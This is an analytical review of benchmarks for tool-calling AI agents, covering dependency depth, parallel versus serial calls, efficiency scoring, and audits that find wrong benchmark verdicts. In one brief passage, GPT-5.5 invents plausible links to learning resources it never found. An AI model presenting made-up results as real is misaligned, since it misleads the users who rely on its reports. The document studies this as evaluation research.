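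One flaw in the comparison is that the program can add extra arrows only to graphs deeper than two. It adds up to 20 at random to a graph of ten functions, but in a graph with a depth of two, an arrow between any two of the nine feeding functions would make the longest chain longer. Deeper tasks may therefore also require the agent to pass more values, which may explain some of the effect of depth.

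Connected distractors did the most harm to most models, while GPT-5 did slightly better with disconnected distractors than with none. The published averages imply that GPT-5 solved 80% of five-function tasks without distractors and about 57% with connected ones, if both averages come from the same runs. Agents can easily ignore a tool that obviously doesn't fit but not one that almost does, which may explain why longer tool lists made little difference in MCPAgentBench.

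### How far small errors add up

Perhaps long tasks are harder only because they give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If each call succeeds independently with probability p, then n calls all succeed with probability pⁿ. GPT-5's 72.5% on five-function tasks implies

p = 0.725^(1/5) ≈ 0.938

or a success rate of about 93.8% per call. At that rate, it should complete 53% of ten-function tasks and 28% of twenty-function tasks. The table makes the same calculation for GPT-5 without distractors and for Qwen3-235B.

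| | 5 functions | 10 functions | 20 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, all tasks | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Predicted from its five-function score | | 53% | 28% |
| GPT-5, tasks without distractors | 80.0% | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Predicted from its five-function score | | 64% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B, all tasks | 11.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| Predicted from its five-function score | | 1.2% | 0.01% |

GPT-5 did worse on long tasks than the arithmetic predicts. Distractors can't be the whole reason, because it also scored well below the prediction without them, although those figures come from only 20 runs with five functions and 45 with ten.

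A more likely reason is that the longer tasks are also deeper. The researchers spread the tasks evenly over the depths they tested, so a quarter of the five-function tasks have a depth of two, which is easy for GPT-5, compared with only a ninth of the ten-function tasks and a tenth of the twenty-function tasks. This would also explain why the prediction works from ten functions to twenty, where the share of easy tasks hardly changes. Squaring GPT-5's 38.2% on ten-function tasks gives 14.6%, and its actual score on twenty-function tasks was 15.0%. Individual calls may also become harder in longer tasks, since the agent has more functions to choose from and more values to keep track of.

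Qwen3-235B did much better on long tasks than predicted. This can happen when some tasks are much easier than others. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half will score 50% at any length. Qwen3-235B may have solved mainly the shallow tasks, regardless of how many functions they had.

The calculation does not apply to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its failed runs averaged 1.1 calls on five-function tasks and 1.3 on twenty-function tasks. The model evidently stopped almost immediately, so its failures did not come from small errors adding up.

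### Keeping track of values

GPT-5's mistakes show that the dependencies were hard because it had to keep track of which values it had obtained and what they were. About 80% of its faulty calls used a value it had not yet obtained, and the other 20% used a wrong value for something it had already looked up. It never called a function that didn't exist or supplied the wrong number of arguments.

As a simple remedy, the researchers then made every function return its own result plus a list of all the values obtained so far, including wrong ones. On five-function tasks with up to 40 connected distractors, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. Because the list only repeated values the model already had, many of its failures must have come from losing track of them. Most of the other models also improved, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B gained little or did slightly worse.

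A low score on serial tasks can therefore be partly due to how the application presents earlier results. A developer could add the same reminder to real tools with a few lines of code, and the agent's score would rise without any change to the model or the dependency graph. Scores also depend on how much the model reasons. With its reasoning set to the minimum, GPT-5 solved more than half of the five-function tasks when there were no distractors, but fewer than 20% when there were.

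FuncBenchGen probably exaggerates the difficulty of real dependencies. An agent can guess that a hotel search comes before a booking, but it can't tell from the name func_yep which function to call next. Real services also tend to return an error when an ID is wrong, whereas FuncBenchGen returns a plausible number. Newer models have also overtaken GPT-5, so the comparisons between settings are more useful than the success rates.

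### Structure and wording

Dependencies caused much less difficulty in a benchmark with real tools. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,228 tools from RapidAPI, the marketplace that also supplied ToolBench's tools, in parallel and serial tasks that need three to more than ten calls.

Each parallel task has a direct and an indirect version with the same reference calls. In one direct version, the user asks for hotel reviews from Priceline, the languages that Booking.com supports, and a list of cities for comparing the cost of living. In the indirect version, the agent has to work out which websites the user means by "a major U.S. hotel aggregator" and "the leading global booking portal".

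For the serial tasks, the researchers designed chains of tools by hand and specified which output of each tool goes into the next. A language model then filled in the details and wrote the requests. One chain finds a song on SoundCloud, fetches its details and downloads the lyrics.

The main score is exact match, the share of tasks for which the model names exactly the tools in the reference solution.

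| Model | Direct parallel | Serial | Indirect parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 0.846 | 0.819 | 0.445 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.851 | 0.807 | 0.442 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.833 | 0.825 | 0.439 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.815 | 0.821 | 0.321 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.817 | 0.693 | 0.155 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.652 | 0.538 | 0.174 |
| Mean of all ten models | 0.787 | 0.731 | 0.314 |

Wording mattered far more than structure. Claude 4 lost 40 points when the wording became indirect but scored only 3 points lower on serial tasks than on direct parallel ones. For the average model, the differences were 47 and 6 points. The gap between serial and direct parallel tasks varied between models. It was about 12 points for GPT-5 mini and less than one for DeepSeek V3.1, while Kimi K2 did very slightly better on serial tasks.

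Exact match understates the difficulty of serial tasks because it compares only the names of the tools. In the main test, the model writes its whole plan at once and puts a placeholder wherever it needs an earlier result, so it can get full marks on a serial task without passing a value from one tool to another. On final answers, which a language model graded, Claude 4 scored 0.905 on direct parallel tasks, 0.813 on serial tasks and 0.517 on indirect parallel tasks. Serial tasks therefore scored 9 points lower than direct parallel tasks, compared with 3 points lower on exact match, while indirect wording still lowered the score by 39 points.

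He and colleagues also ran Claude models as agents that read each result before continuing. On exact match, Claude 4 gained about 5 points on direct parallel tasks but only 1 on serial tasks, where one would expect reading the results to help most. A separate score for arguments rose by 5 points on serial tasks and by 2 or 3 on direct parallel ones. This makes sense if reading the results mainly helps an agent fill in the arguments that depend on them.

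The measured effect of wording also depends partly on how answers are scored. Exact match gives no partial credit, so a model that misses one tool out of seven scores zero. Claude 4 named 86% of the required tools on direct tasks and 67% on indirect ones, a gap of 19 points, compared with 40 under exact match. Some indirect requests are also ambiguous. Several companies fit the description of a major American hotel aggregator, but the reference solution accepts only Priceline, so a sensible choice can count as a mistake.

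The serial tasks have no indirect version, so it is unclear how the difficulty of indirect wording combines with that of serial calls. Indirect wording might reduce accuracy more in serial tasks, because choosing the wrong first tool spoils every later step. It might also reduce accuracy less, because each result gives the agent a clue about what to do next.

### A newer model on indirect requests

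*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), a study of memory for agents, tested GPT-5.5 on the indirect parallel tasks. Without memory of earlier tasks, it answered 68.1% correctly over 720 runs. This is not directly comparable with Claude 4's 51.7%. GPT-5.5 had to find its tools with a search function instead of reading them in a list, which made the tasks harder. But after a wrong call, it received a message to reconsider its choice of tool or arguments and could try again, which made them easier.

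GPT-5.5 found 75% of the required tools, called 68% of them, and made 66% of the required calls with the right arguments. Most of its failures therefore came during the search, when it had to work out from an indirect description which tools to look for. A better grasp of dependencies would not have helped, since the tasks contain no dependencies.

### Whether the categories measure different abilities

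One category can be harder than another without measuring a different ability. Multiplying four-digit numbers is harder than multiplying two-digit numbers, but few people would call it a separate skill. Better evidence of separate abilities would be a change to a model that raises its score in one category without affecting its scores in the others.

Popescu and colleagues tested such a change in August 2026. An ordinary language model passes its input through a stack of layers once for each token it writes. A looped model repeats some of those layers, so it computes for longer without more parameters. The Ouro models, which were built this way from the start, repeat their layers up to four times.

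The cleanest comparison pairs two small ordinary models, OLMo-2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, with looped versions that other researchers had made from them. Popescu and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same training on examples of tool calls. The table shows BFCL scores in percent, first for the ordinary version and then for the looped one.

| Model | Simple | Multiple | Parallel | Parallel-multiple |
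|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 59.2 → 55.0 | 50.0 → 58.0 | 14.5 → 26.5 | 12.5 → 14.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.8 → 43.5 | 28.5 → 40.5 | 14.0 → 31.0 | 5.0 → 6.0 |

They conclude that looping helps most when a task needs several calls. The parallel column supports this, with gains of 12 and 17 points. On API-Bank, where most of the tested tasks need only one call, the same two models changed by 3 points or less. Other results fit the conclusion less well. Scores on parallel-multiple tasks, which also need several calls, hardly moved, and Llama's score on simple tasks rose by almost 14 points.

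Changing the number of repetitions within a single model gives better evidence, because the training stays the same. For Ouro-1.4B and the looped Llama, scores on simple tasks levelled off early, while scores in the other three categories kept rising with further repetitions. Scores on NESTFUL, where later calls use earlier results, also rose. Scores for the larger Ouro-2.6B levelled off after three repetitions in every category, so they were less informative.

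One NESTFUL task requires turning a list of numbers into text and then tidying the text with a second function. After one pass through its layers, Ouro-1.4B wrote a single call to a function that didn't exist. With two passes, it wrote two calls, but the first was still to a nonexistent function and the reference to its result was invalid. With three passes, both calls and the link between them were correct. The extra computation seems to have improved the plan as well as the format, though Popescu and colleagues caution that their examples may not be typical.

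### A habit of making one call

The same experiments show a much larger gap between categories, and it has little to do with looping. The next table compares versions of three models on BFCL. "Hermes" is the public set of tool-calling examples that Popescu and colleagues used for training, and "publisher's version" is the model the developer released after its own training to follow instructions.

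| Model and version | Simple | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained on Hermes | 94.3% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, publisher's version | 93.0% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained on Hermes | 88.2% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, publisher's version | 33.8% | 0.0% |
| Ouro-2.6B, before training on Hermes | 80.5% | 2.0% |
| Ouro-2.6B, trained on Hermes | 92.3% | 83.0% |

The two versions of Qwen3-4B are almost equal on simple tasks but 85 points apart on parallel ones. Errors in individual calls can't explain the parallel gap, because if the Hermes version got each call right 94.3% of the time, it would complete about 89% of two-call tasks and 79% of four-call tasks.

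A likely explanation is that the model writes one correct call and stops. BFCL requires every call in the same response, so such a model would fail nearly every parallel task. The model's function F1 on NESTFUL fits this explanation. It was 0.46, compared with 0.97 for the publisher's version, and a model that names only the first of four required functions would score 0.4. But Popescu and colleagues don't show the model's responses, so it might instead have written several calls in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

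In either case, the 2.5% probably doesn't mean that Qwen3-4B can't split a request into independent parts. Training can also change this behaviour quickly. The same training examples that left Qwen3-4B at 2.5% raised Ouro-2.6B from 2.0% to 83.0%. The parallel category measures something the simple category misses, but part of what it measures seems to be a habit of output format. A developer who sees a very low parallel score next to a high simple score should read a few responses before deciding that the model cannot plan.

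The gap also affects the case for looping. After the same training, Ouro-2.6B beat Qwen3-4B by 80 points on parallel tasks. It beat Llama-3.2-3B, which did learn to write several calls, by 14 points on parallel tasks and 4 on simple ones. The comparison with Llama gives a more believable estimate of looping's benefit, although Ouro and Llama also differ in their original training.

### Splitting a task into parts

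In *D-CORE*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that the ability to break a task into smaller ones separates easy tool use from hard. They studied the Qwen3 models, which can write out their reasoning before they act. On BFCL's parallel tasks and on requests that need no call, these models did better with reasoning than without it, and they beat xLAM2, a family of models trained specifically for tool use. They fell behind xLAM2 on multi-turn conversations.

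| Model | Single-turn, non-live | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-8B with ordinary reinforcement learning | 88.9% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with D-CORE training | 86.4% | 63.8% |
| xLAM2-8B | 84.4% | 69.1% |

Qwen3-8B scores higher than xLAM2-8B in one column and far lower in the other, which would be odd if both columns measured the same ability at different levels of difficulty. D-CORE training nearly doubled Qwen3-8B's multi-turn score and slightly lowered its single-turn score. These results are good evidence that single-turn and multi-turn tasks measure different abilities. They are weaker evidence about serial and parallel tasks, because the multi-turn conversations also involve changing state and several user messages.

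Xu, Wu and colleagues blame the low multi-turn scores on what they call "Lazy Reasoning". They sorted Qwen3-8B's reasoning into four types of thought and found that, in multi-turn conversations, the model spent a lot of time reconsidering its ideas and very little dividing up the task. Lazy reasoning accounted for 45% of its multi-turn errors before D-CORE training and 6% afterwards.

They support this diagnosis with two experiments. In the first, they joined simple requests into longer ones, and accuracy fell as the number of parts grew. This is weak evidence, since compounding errors would have the same effect. In the second, they told the model to split each task into parts and work through them in order, and accuracy on multi-turn tasks rose. This is more convincing because the tasks stayed the same.

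D-CORE training builds on the second experiment. The model sees a request with its reference solution, splits the request into smaller tasks, and reasons through each one. D-CORE joins these pieces into complete examples and trains the model on them. This training makes the model's reasoning less varied, so D-CORE then uses reinforcement learning to restore some of the variety.

One of the D-CORE paper's own examples doesn't quite fit the diagnosis. A user wants to set a travel budget of 50,000 Chinese yuan, but the budget tool accepts only dollars. Qwen3-8B's reasoning correctly lists the conversion first and the budget second, but the model then sends both calls together, with the placeholder "exchanged_value" where the dollar amount should be. After D-CORE training, the model makes the conversion, gets the result of 7,142.86 and uses it to set the budget. The original model had already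 split up the task and identified the dependency, but it didn't wait for the result of the first call before making the second. Almost the same response would have been correct in NESTFUL's format, where a call can refer to an earlier result.

Some of the benefit of training probably came from the correct solutions in the examples, not just from practice in splitting tasks. On tau-bench, the customer service benchmark, Qwen3-8B scored 29.0% before this training. It scored 37.1% after training on examples based on reference solutions, but only 29.6% when the solutions came from a stronger model. The model had split up the tasks successfully about 93% of the time in both cases, so if only that practice mattered, the two sets of examples should have helped about equally.

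Splitting up a request matters for parallel tasks as well. In one of GPT-5.5's indirect tasks, a user preparing a class presentation wanted three independent things: a fact about the number 42, learning resources on diversity, and an example of how to use the word "excellent". According to *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens*, GPT-5.5 made one broad search for tools, found only a dictionary, and invented plausible links to the learning resources. When it had lessons from earlier tasks, it searched separately for each part and found all three tools.

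## Whether calling in parallel is a property of the task or of the agent

A traveller asks an agent for the weather in Paris and London. The agent looks up Paris, reads the result, and then looks up London. On one view, the agent has failed to plan, because it didn't notice that the two lookups were independent. Liu and colleagues take this view in MCPAgentBench, where such a run gets no credit for efficiency. On the other view, the agent has solved the task, but more slowly than necessary, and a benchmark should record speed separately from success.

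Part of the disagreement comes from the word "parallel", which can describe three things:

- Calls that could run together. This depends on the task, since the calls must have no dependency between them.
- A model that issues the calls together. This depends on the model and on the settings that the developer chose.
- Software that runs the calls together. This depends on the application. The sample code in OpenAI's guide, for example, loops through the calls in a response and finishes each one before it starts the next.

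The label "parallel" in MCPAgentBench describes the task, while the efficiency score depends on what the model does.

### How long two calls take

Let m be the time the model needs for one response, and let t₁ and t₂ be the times the two lookups take. The traveller's wait includes the last response, in which the agent answers the traveller. Suppose m is 2 seconds, t₁ is 3 seconds and t₂ is 4 seconds.

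| Arrangement | Total time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model issues the calls in separate steps | 3m + t₁ + t₂ | 13 seconds |
| The model issues them together, and the software runs them one after the other | 2m + t₁ + t₂ | 11 seconds |
| The model issues them together, and the software runs them at the same time | 2m + the longer of t₁ and t₂ | 8 seconds |

Issuing the calls together saves one model response, and running them together saves the time of the shorter lookup. If the tools are very fast, nearly all the saving comes from needing one fewer model response. Finding and booking a hotel with ordinary calls always takes 3m + t₁ + t₂, because the agent has to read the hotel's ID before it can book.

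### LLMCompiler

An application can also work out the schedule itself. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, built a system with three parts:

1. A planner, which is a language model, lists the calls and their dependencies. Where a call needs an earlier result, the planner writes a placeholder, as in HuggingGPT.
2. A task fetching unit, which is ordinary code, releases each call as soon as the calls it depends on have finished, and replaces the placeholders with their results.
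3. An executor runs the released calls at the same time.

If a user asks how much Microsoft's market value must rise to exceed Apple's, the searches for the two companies' values run in parallel, and the calculation starts once both finish. The software can start the first search while the planner is still writing the rest of the plan. If the results require a different plan, the planner writes a new one.

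The researchers compared LLMCompiler with ReAct and with OpenAI's parallel calling feature, which was new at the time. In ReAct, the model makes one call, reads the result and then decides on the next. The table gives the results with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| | One call at a time | OpenAI's parallel calls | LLMCompiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent searches: time | 7.12 s | 4.42 s | 3.95 s |
| Two independent searches: accuracy | 62.5% | 62.1% | 62.0% |
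| Eight independent searches: time | 20.47 s | 7.42 s | 5.47 s |
| Eight independent searches: accuracy | 72.5% | 77.0% | 77.1% |

The largest savings came from the questions with eight searches, where LLMCompiler was 3.7 times faster than ReAct and 6.7 times cheaper.

With two searches, the three methods were about equally accurate, but the agent that searched one at a time was slower. With eight, it was also less accurate. Kim, Moon and colleagues found that ReAct agents sometimes repeated a call or stopped before they had all the information, despite added instructions against both. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, LLMCompiler with GPT-4 bought the right item 55.6% of the time and ReAct 35.2%, although LLMCompiler took longer (26.7 seconds against 19.9). LLMCompiler opened all the products a search found, whereas ReAct often chose before looking at enough of them.

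Making one call at a time can therefore lead an agent to do less work, and to do it more slowly. But an agent that stops early or buys the wrong item already fails an ordinary test of success. These results don't justify penalizing an agent that makes all the necessary calls one at a time and gets the right answer.

### Calls per step and token use

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence. The benchmark has 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting planner. Each task requires changes to a database, and a run succeeds only if the final database is exactly right. Many tasks involve independent lookups, such as looking up the schedules of several colleagues. The table shows five models' averages on 265 of the tasks.

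| Model | Success rate | Calls | Steps | Calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.8% | 60.4 | 12.5 | 4.8 |
| Grok-4.5 | 64.7% | 59.0 | 30.4 | 1.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% | 51.7 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 48.6% | 49.4 | 25.7 | 1.9 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 40.6% | 52.9 | 9.5 | 5.6 |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.5 made almost the same number of calls, but Grok-4.5 took more than twice as many steps. Grok-4.5 still succeeded more often than GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3, which made about three times as many calls per step as it did. This is evidence against treating separate calls as a sign of poor planning.

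The slower style seems to use more tokens. Grok-4.5 and Seed-2.1-Pro averaged 1.18 million tokens per task across all tasks, compared with 0.44 million for the models that issued at least four calls per step. Zheng and colleagues conclude that weak parallel calling directly increases token use.

The mechanism is plausible because the model rereads the whole conversation at every step. Suppose an agent needs 60 calls, its instructions take 5,000 tokens, and each result adds 500. By the time it answers, it has read about 620,000 tokens if it issues two calls per step, and about 260,000 if it issues five. The ratio of these totals is 2.4, close to the observed 2.7.

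But the finding is a correlation across eleven models, and only two of them issued few calls per step. Those two may use more tokens for other reasons, such as longer reasoning. Muse Spark 1.1, which the researchers tested separately, issued about 4.6 calls per step but still used a large number of tokens because it made more calls than any other model. A better test would compare the same model with parallel calls switched on and off.

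Using more tokens doesn't always cost more either. Grok-4.5 cost about $0.50 per task and GPT-5.5 about $1.79, because Grok-4.5 has a lower price per token. Providers also give a large discount on text that a model has recently processed, which reduces the cost of reprocessing the conversation.

### Scoring efficiency apart from success

Kim, Cho and colleagues (September 2026) count calls and steps separately in their benchmark of South Korean public services. The tasks average 4.92 calls but 3.32 steps. The difference is largest in local government, with 5.41 calls in 2.76 steps, and smallest in law, with 3.55 calls in 3.00 steps.

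An agent solves a task if its answer, the final state of the system, or both are right, depending on the task. A separate action score is the average of correctness and efficiency. Correctness is the share of the reference calls that the agent made, in any order. Efficiency is

E = ½ × [(1 − D/N) + R/N]

where N is the number of calls the agent made, D the number of needless duplicates among them, and R the number of calls in the reference solution. If the agent exceeds the task's limit on calls, E is 0.

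The formula does not include the number of steps. An agent that looks up Paris and then London has N = 2, D = 0 and R = 2, so its efficiency is 1, the same as if it had looked up both cities at once. An agent that looks up Paris twice and London once has an efficiency of 0.67. Unnecessary calls lower the score, but making the necessary calls one at a time instead of in parallel does not, so a developer who cares about speed would have to measure it separately.

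Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved more tasks on the first attempt than GPT-5.1 (46.6% against 37.1%) but had a lower action score (0.43 against 0.59), a difference that a single combined score could hide. The action score covers only the tasks that a model solved, so Claude's may be lower partly because it solved longer tasks.

Training on parallel calls may help a model even when the scoring doesn't reward them. When the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on purely serial examples, its success rate rose from 17.6% to 23.3%. With a set of parallel and mixed examples, it rose from 17.6% to 30.8%. That set was also larger, so the extra gain may not come entirely from the parallel calls.

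### Parallel calling as an instruction

A benchmark can avoid the dispute by telling the agent how to arrange its calls. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CCTU*, added explicit rules to 200 tool-use tasks. Three of their twelve kinds of rule concern the arrangement of calls:

- A sequential dependency requires one tool before another, such as authorization before access to certain data.
- A parallel dependency requires two tools together, such as a logging tool in the same step as an update.
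- A parallel call count sets a minimum and maximum number of calls that the agent may issue together.

A program checks every response. It rejects any call that breaks either kind of dependency and returns an explanation to the agent. It ignores parallel calls above the maximum and stops the agent from finishing with fewer than the minimum. The researchers added the two parallel rules only to tasks with independent parts, and the sequential rule only to tasks that need several dependent calls.

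Under these rules, a parallel dependency specifies which calls must be made together, whereas a dependency graph can only show which calls may be. An agent that makes the update first and the log entry afterwards has disobeyed an instruction, which is a good reason to mark it down. The traveller who asked about Paris and London gave no such instruction, so an agent that makes those calls one after the other hasn't disobeyed one.

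Each task combines about seven kinds of rule, so the overall success rates don't isolate these three. No model solved 20% of the tasks without breaking a rule. GPT-5.2 did best, at 18.2%, and its rate fell from 24.7% on the simplest tasks to 10.0% on those that combined parallel and dependent parts. Ye and colleagues also measured how often each model broke each kind of rule. Models broke the rules about arranging calls less often than they broke limits on resources, such as the total number of calls, and requirements on the final answer.

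### Provider settings and the zeros in MCPAgentBench

A setting can prevent a model from making calls in parallel. According to OpenAI's guide, a model can make several calls per response by default, but a developer can set parallel_tool_calls to false, which limits each response to at most one call. In an example from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, GPT-4.1 mini made one call with the option off, even though the request told it to call the tool twice. OpenAI recommends turning parallel calls off for one version of GPT-4.1 nano, which sometimes called the same tool several times.

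A restriction of this kind could explain why o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 scored zero on MCPAgentBench's parallel tasks under the efficiency score. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, stated in its launch announcement, *o3 and o4-mini unlock enterprise agent workflows with next-level reasoning AI*, that both models supported parallel calls, but its feature table lists them as lacking that support.

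Developers on OpenAI's forum mostly reported results that agree with the table. In *Parallel Tool-use Documentation for API models?*, one found that GPT-4o issued parallel calls and o3 did not. In *What models support parallel_tool_calls, and when to use it?*, another reported that o3 returned an error when `parallel_tool_calls` was set to true. A contributor to *O3-mini API with tools only ever returns 1 tool no matter prompt* found that o4-mini lacked the wrapper that GPT-4.1 mini uses to send several calls at once. These are individual reports, but they make it plausible that a limit in the interface explains two of the three zeros.

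GPT-5's zero is harder to explain. Microsoft's documentation listed parallel calls as supported unless the developer set the model's reasoning to the minimum, so the zero could come from that setting, from the parallel-call option, or from the model's own tendency.

The scores look more like the result of a fixed limit than a habit. The zeros cover 337 runs in which the three models made the right calls. On serial tasks, each model scored the same whether or not the arrangement counted, as expected if it could issue only one call per step. DeepSeek V3.2 also preferred separate calls, but it issued calls together in 18 of its 55 successful runs on everyday parallel tasks.

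This is suggestive, but the cause remains unknown. Liu and colleagues ran the models through AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and used the providers' official interfaces where they could, but they don't report whether parallel calls were enabled. Their code is public, so someone could rerun the tasks with parallel calls enabled and inspect the raw responses. Until then, the zeros are weak evidence that these models can't recognize independent calls.

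### Programs that contain many calls

The number of steps becomes even less informative when an agent can write programs. A model that needs 40 weather lookups can write a short loop to make them instead of requesting each one, and the application runs the whole program as one step. The lookups may still run one after another, because an ordinary loop finishes each call before it starts the next.

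*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with ordinary tool calls on tasks that used ten servers. A turn was one call, or one whole program, plus the reasoning that followed it. Ordinary agents often needed dozens of turns, while agents that wrote programs usually needed one. The programs also used fewer tokens and less time on average, and the quality of the results was similar on most tasks.

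The change in what counts as a turn accounts for part of this difference. The ordinary agents also worked through independent branches one at a time, so parallel calls alone might have given them some of the same savings. Zheng and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because their models could already issue calls in parallel. When those models could also write programs, the average number of steps fell by about a third, from 14.9 to 9.9. The number of calls the models issued directly fell from 60.4 to 15.9, although this excludes the calls the programs made.

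Using programs to issue calls nearly removed the difference in step counts between the fast and slow styles. Grok-4.5 went from 30.4 steps to 9.9, and GPT-5.5 from 12.5 to 7.9. The tasks and their dependencies hadn't changed, so most of Grok-4.5's extra steps must have come from how it issued its calls.

Programs saved time and also raised success rates for all eleven models. The gains were largest on tasks that required filtering or collecting a lot of data, which a loop does reliably, and smaller on tasks that required exact judgments about limits or availability.

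Felendler and colleagues found that programs suited tasks in which one result leads to many independent calls. Ordinary calls worked better when the agent had to judge each result before deciding what to do next, as in an open-ended search for relevant articles. The model has to write a program's conditions in advance, and some programs failed because it had left out a branch. An agent working step by step can notice such a gap and adapt.

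### Calls that change something

Making two changes in parallel can be risky even when neither call needs the other's result, although reading two weather forecasts in parallel is harmless. Suppose a traveller has $100 and asks an agent to book an $80 room and a $60 train ticket. If the software runs both bookings at once, both may pass the balance check before either payment goes through, and the account is overdrawn. If the traveller wants a room at a second hotel only if the first is unavailable, an agent that sends both bookings at once may end up with two rooms.

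Repeated calls can do similar damage. Kim, Cho and colleagues give the example of a tool that adds fuel to a tank. If the user wants 20 units, two calls for 10 units each are correct, but a call for 20 followed by a call for 10 overfills the tank. A scorer that only checks whether the reference call is present would miss the mistake.

An agent that issues changes together also cannot learn from the first result before making the rest. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tasks, a player wanted to mark a friend as a favourite. A model called Hy3 misread which of two fields recorded this and changed the wrong one. It later set the right field but never undid the first change, so it failed the task. If it had made the same mistake for a dozen friends in one step, it would have written a dozen wrong entries before it saw any result.

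Rerunning a failed program can also repeat actions that had already succeeded. The agents that Felendler and colleagues tested rewrite a program that fails and run it again. If the first version books a hotel and then crashes while fetching the invoice, the second may book the room again unless it checks for an existing booking.

A careful developer might therefore let an agent look things up in parallel but make it wait for each change to finish before starting the next. That agent would get no credit in MCPAgentBench's efficiency score for two independent bookings if the reference solution put them in one step. The penalty is easier to defend for tasks that only read data, or when the user has asked for speed.

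## Whether category labels and reference solutions are correct

A label such as "serial" is a claim about every good solution to a task, so one good solution without dependent calls makes the label wrong. A reference solution is only one good solution. It can show that two dependent calls are enough for the task, but not that the task needs them.

### One request, four solutions

Suppose a traveller asks which currency to take to the country whose capital is Lisbon. The benchmark's reference solution has two calls. The first looks up the country and returns Portugal, and the second takes "Portugal" and returns the euro. The benchmark labels the task serial because the second call uses the first call's output. Depending on the tools and the model, an agent could also get the right answer in three other ways.

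| Solution | Calls | Depth | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the country, then its currency (the reference) | 2 | 2 | Serial |
| Call a city guide that returns Lisbon's country, language and currency | 1 | 1 | Single |
| Fetch a list of capitals and a list of currencies in one step, then match them | 2 | 1 | Parallel |
| Answer "the euro" from memory | 0 | 0 | No call |

A designer can't see these shortcuts by reading the reference solution, because they depend on the other tools in the list and on what the model can answer without a tool. If the designer adds the city guide as a distractor, the task needs only one call, so its label becomes wrong.

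The designer could define "serial" as describing only the reference solution. The label would then be correct, but a high score on serial tasks would no longer show that an agent can pass a result from one call to the next. It would be better to remove the shortcuts by leaving out the city guide and asking about something the model can't know, such as the ID of a hotel booking.

This problem may explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently solved some of MCPAgentBench's serial tasks without waiting for the first result. Labels taken from a tool graph are no more reliable if the graph's edges are arbitrary, as they are in TaskBench's daily-life services.

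The wording of a request is a poor guide to its call structure. *FamilyTool* (2025) treats "Can you call the restaurant my mom likes?" as a single tool call with an argument that takes several steps of reasoning to work out, although the request seems to require separate calls to find the user's mother, find her favourite restaurant and phone it. If the agent already has the family's details, only the phone call requires a tool.

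### The July 2026 audit

A benchmark can score a run wrongly even if the label is right. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) compared the official verdicts on 496 runs from four benchmarks with the judgments of human experts. The researchers tested Kimi K2.6 on the retail part of tau²-bench, and MiniMax M2.7 on BFCL and two collections of MCP tasks, MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench.

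Three experts reviewed the complete record of each run, including the request, the calls, their results, any changes to the stored data and the final reply. They decided whether the agent had done what the user wanted, and settled disagreements by discussion. The work took 89 hours, or just under 11 minutes per run. If all three read every run, each spent less than four minutes per run on average, which is quick for a long conversation.

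| Benchmark | Main method of scoring | Runs | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau²-bench, retail | Final database and checks on the reply | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Language model checks the claims in the reply | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL, version 4 | Matching of calls and final state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model as judge | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| All four | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

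The overall rate of 18.5% depends on how many runs came from each benchmark, so the separate rates are more useful. Those rates also depend on the models tested, since a model that often produces unusual but valid solutions will lead to more wrong verdicts. The 200 BFCL runs cover about 4% of that benchmark's tasks.

Vaghasiya and colleagues found that benchmarks wrongly failed some runs and wrongly passed others, but they published separate counts only for tau²-bench. According to the experts, tau²-bench wrongly failed eight runs and wrongly passed three, so the official score was about 4.5 points too low. For the other 81 errors, it is unclear whether the benchmarks overstated or understated the agents' performance.

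In one example, a user asked to cancel two flight reservations and asked for the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly gave the total as $708. It also made all five expected calls and left the database in the correct state. The run still failed because the scoring program required "1628" in the reply, a total that included flights the user was cancelling. Vaghasiya and colleagues list this case under retail although it concerns an airline, so it may not be one of the 11 errors they counted.

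The opposite error occurred when a user asked to return two orders. The agent transferred the user to a human without returning anything, and it passed because the expected database was also unchanged. The reference solution may be wrong, since it evidently contained no return.

In a closer review of 50 of BFCL's multi-turn tasks, 20 of the 25 official failures were labeled "state mismatch". In some of these, the agent had left out a necessary action. In others, it failed over a punctuation mark or a stored field unrelated to the request, or because the program stopped checking before the agent corrected its mistake. A developer couldn't tell from the label alone whether the agent or the check was at fault.

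The language-model judges made different errors. They credited agents with work that had not happened, or looked only at the final answer. LiveMCPBench's judge also writes new criteria for each task on every run. Over 23 complete reruns with the same agent and settings, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent's behaviour also varied between runs, which accounts for part of that range.

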